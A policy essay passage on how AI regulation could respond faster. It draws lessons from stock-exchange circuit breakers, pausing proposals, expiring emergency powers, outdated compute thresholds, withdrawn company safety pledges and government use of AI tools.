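Stock exchanges have long had rules that pause trading when prices move too sharply. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss, in what became known as the flash crash. Automated systems were trading far faster than any official could react. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software was set to pause trading in an important share-index future for five seconds when orders would have moved the price too far. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned, and prices then steadied.

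The rule for the whole stock market did not help because it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m., and the crash was at its worst around 2:45. Thirty-five days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, approved trading pauses for individual shares. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the broader S&P 500 index has normally halted the whole market for 15 minutes. That rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020 without an official first having to decide whether there was a panic.

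Automatic rules can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

AI regulators would lack several advantages that exchanges have. A share price is public and exact, while Anthropic and METR disagreed over whether the pace of research had doubled. An exchange can stop everyone's trades at once, so no trader gains by ignoring the halt. A mistaken halt delays trading by minutes but could delay AI training by weeks.

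*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or let a single auditor test all their models and all pause if any model fails. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The single-auditor version is the most like a stock exchange, since one failure stops every developer who has joined. It would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI complains it suffered when it paused alone.

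OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first proposed threshold in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) is whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity as one measure of progress. Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Koh and Sanguanmoo's caps could limit either speed or capability, because a regulator could raise them slowly or stop raising them.

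A rule that relies on testing a model when it reaches a threshold saves time only if someone has already developed a reliable test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on unstated prerequisites.

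### Delegated powers and expiry dates

Someone also needs the power to act when the threshold is reached. A legislature can grant it in advance, as Congress did when it created the emergency power that the FDA later used for COVID-19 vaccines. The drawback is that fewer elected officials take part in the eventual decision.

An expiry date limits this loss of control. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Expiry also limits the damage from a hasty rule. If the Delaney Clause had expired after ten years, Congress would have had to reconsider it in 1968.

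A good rule with an expiry date may lapse because opponents block its renewal or legislators are busy with something else. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to let broad emergency powers expire but keep basic reporting duties in force until the legislature repeals them, because officials need the information to make other decisions.

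### Thresholds that go out of date

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer can match a model that needed 10^26 operations using a third as many after one year and a ninth as many after two. At the tenfold rate some estimates give, a tenth would be enough after one year. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering models with the capabilities that led legislators to choose it. It also covers more models that are no longer exceptional as companies buy more computing power.

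The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act. In California, a state department has to recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. The European arrangement is faster and probably better suited to a technical number that experts know will become outdated.

Some laws also use a company's size. The legal publication Lawfare notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply certain provisions only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. Better algorithms do not make a revenue threshold obsolete, but a well-funded company could stay below it by keeping its best models for its own research. Such a company is the most likely source of a sudden takeoff.

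Lists of risks also go out of date. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei concludes from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy that about 95% of the effort spent on a fixed checklist goes to items that turn out not to matter, while the biggest risks are missing from the list. He has an interest in flexible rules, since his company would have to follow them. Still, the list should be revised regularly, which requires a regulator with enough expert staff. Leaving the revisions to the companies would remove the advantage of having decided in advance.

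### Promises that companies withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

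The pledge had lasted 29 months. It would fail the test that Koh and Sanguanmoo apply to a regulator's policy, because the company had a reason to replace it once rivals were close behind. A threshold in a voluntary policy saves time only if the company still wants to act when a model crosses it.

Some promises are also difficult to keep. Companies have made if-then commitments, such as promising a certain level of security if their models reach a certain capability. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes a debate over whether a company can keep its models safe from a determined state. If it cannot, a company that has promised this level of protection has to stop or break its word.

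Anthropic's delays this autumn show that a company can slow down without a binding pledge. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. But that promise has no threshold, and the company itself would decide when to stop. A law binds more firmly, but governments can also change their rules. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

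### AI in government

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. AI could speed up some of these institutions' work. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

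More specialised tools may save more time. Consult, a British government tool, sorted over 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and its results closely matched those of officials who had read the responses. The public still had a full chance to comment, so sorting responses faster does little harm to legitimacy if officials check the results.

AI can save only a limited amount of time on a whole rule. An American federal rule takes about 48 months on average, including about ten months of waiting periods required by the procedure. If research and drafting take half of the remaining 38 months, and AI makes this work ten times as fast, the total falls to about 31 months. Even if AI did this work instantly, it would save only about two more months, because the other 29 are taken up by waiting periods and disagreements between people.

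AI also makes it easier to create work for institutions. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that some 18 million were fake. People faked those comments without today's AI, which could write millions that all looked different. If comments, applications and lawsuits arrive faster than officials can process them, response times will rise despite better tools.

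Standard labels might also speed up compliance checks. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI system carry a machine-readable label covering bias, energy use and the origin of its data, which regulators in different countries could check against their own rules. The proposal is based on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the US government began to require from its suppliers after a 2021 executive order. Governments can impose such purchasing conditions without waiting for a treaty. But the proposed metrics do not include dangerous capabilities or the speed of AI research. A label can also be wrong, and Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's behaviour may change after certification.

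Speed becomes a problem when nobody has really considered the decision. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. The councillor who had proposed it told his colleagues this only after the vote. They had voted on the text, so the ordinance was valid, but they might have read it differently if they had known. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report it had prepared with AI that contained invented references.

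AI can summarise evidence for a legislator, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people whom a law affects. Those people need time to understand a proposal, talk to one another and object. An official who signs a decision also has to understand it well enough to defend it in court. If governments save time by skipping these steps, they risk causing the gradual loss of human control that a faster response is supposed to prevent.

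### Decisions that can wait for better advice

Governments do not have to settle every question about AI now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave many problems until they have AI advisers far better than any human expert. Working on those problems today would then be like spending months on a calculation shortly before the invention of the computer.

One argument against leaving all preparation until AI can give reliable advice is that some problems will arrive first. In other cases the advice will come in time but the preparations will not, because building institutions or equipment takes years. Opportunities may also disappear early. Countries and companies may be willing to agree to share power or wealth while none of them knows who will lead, but whoever has won by the time the advice arrives will have little reason to share. And a small group that controlled the best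 AI could ignore good advice or keep it from everyone else.

The table applies these criteria to a few examples.

| Decision | Take it now or wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How rival countries could verify limits on AI | Now | The equipment and inspections need years of preparation |
| Who may give orders to a government's AI systems | Now | Whoever gains control of the systems could block later changes |
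| Whether countries will share the gains from AI | Now, in principle | None can be sure of winning |
| The exact formula for sharing the gains | Wait | AI advisers could compare many options, and little is lost meanwhile |
| Detailed rules for inventions that do not yet exist | Usually wait | Nobody knows what they will be, though a first user might gain a permanent advantage |

The Institute for Progress applies similar reasoning to cooperation with China. It wants the two governments to start preparing verification measures in their existing dialogue, which would keep an agreement possible without committing either side to one. If they wait until both want a slowdown, they may need years to work out how to verify it.

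Governments that plan to rely on AI advice need to work out early how to test whether the advice is sound and whether the company that supplies it has influenced the answers. They could start by asking AI systems questions whose answers experts can check, and by comparing systems from competing developers. If officials first try this during a crisis, they will have to choose between trusting advice they cannot assess and waiting for human experts.
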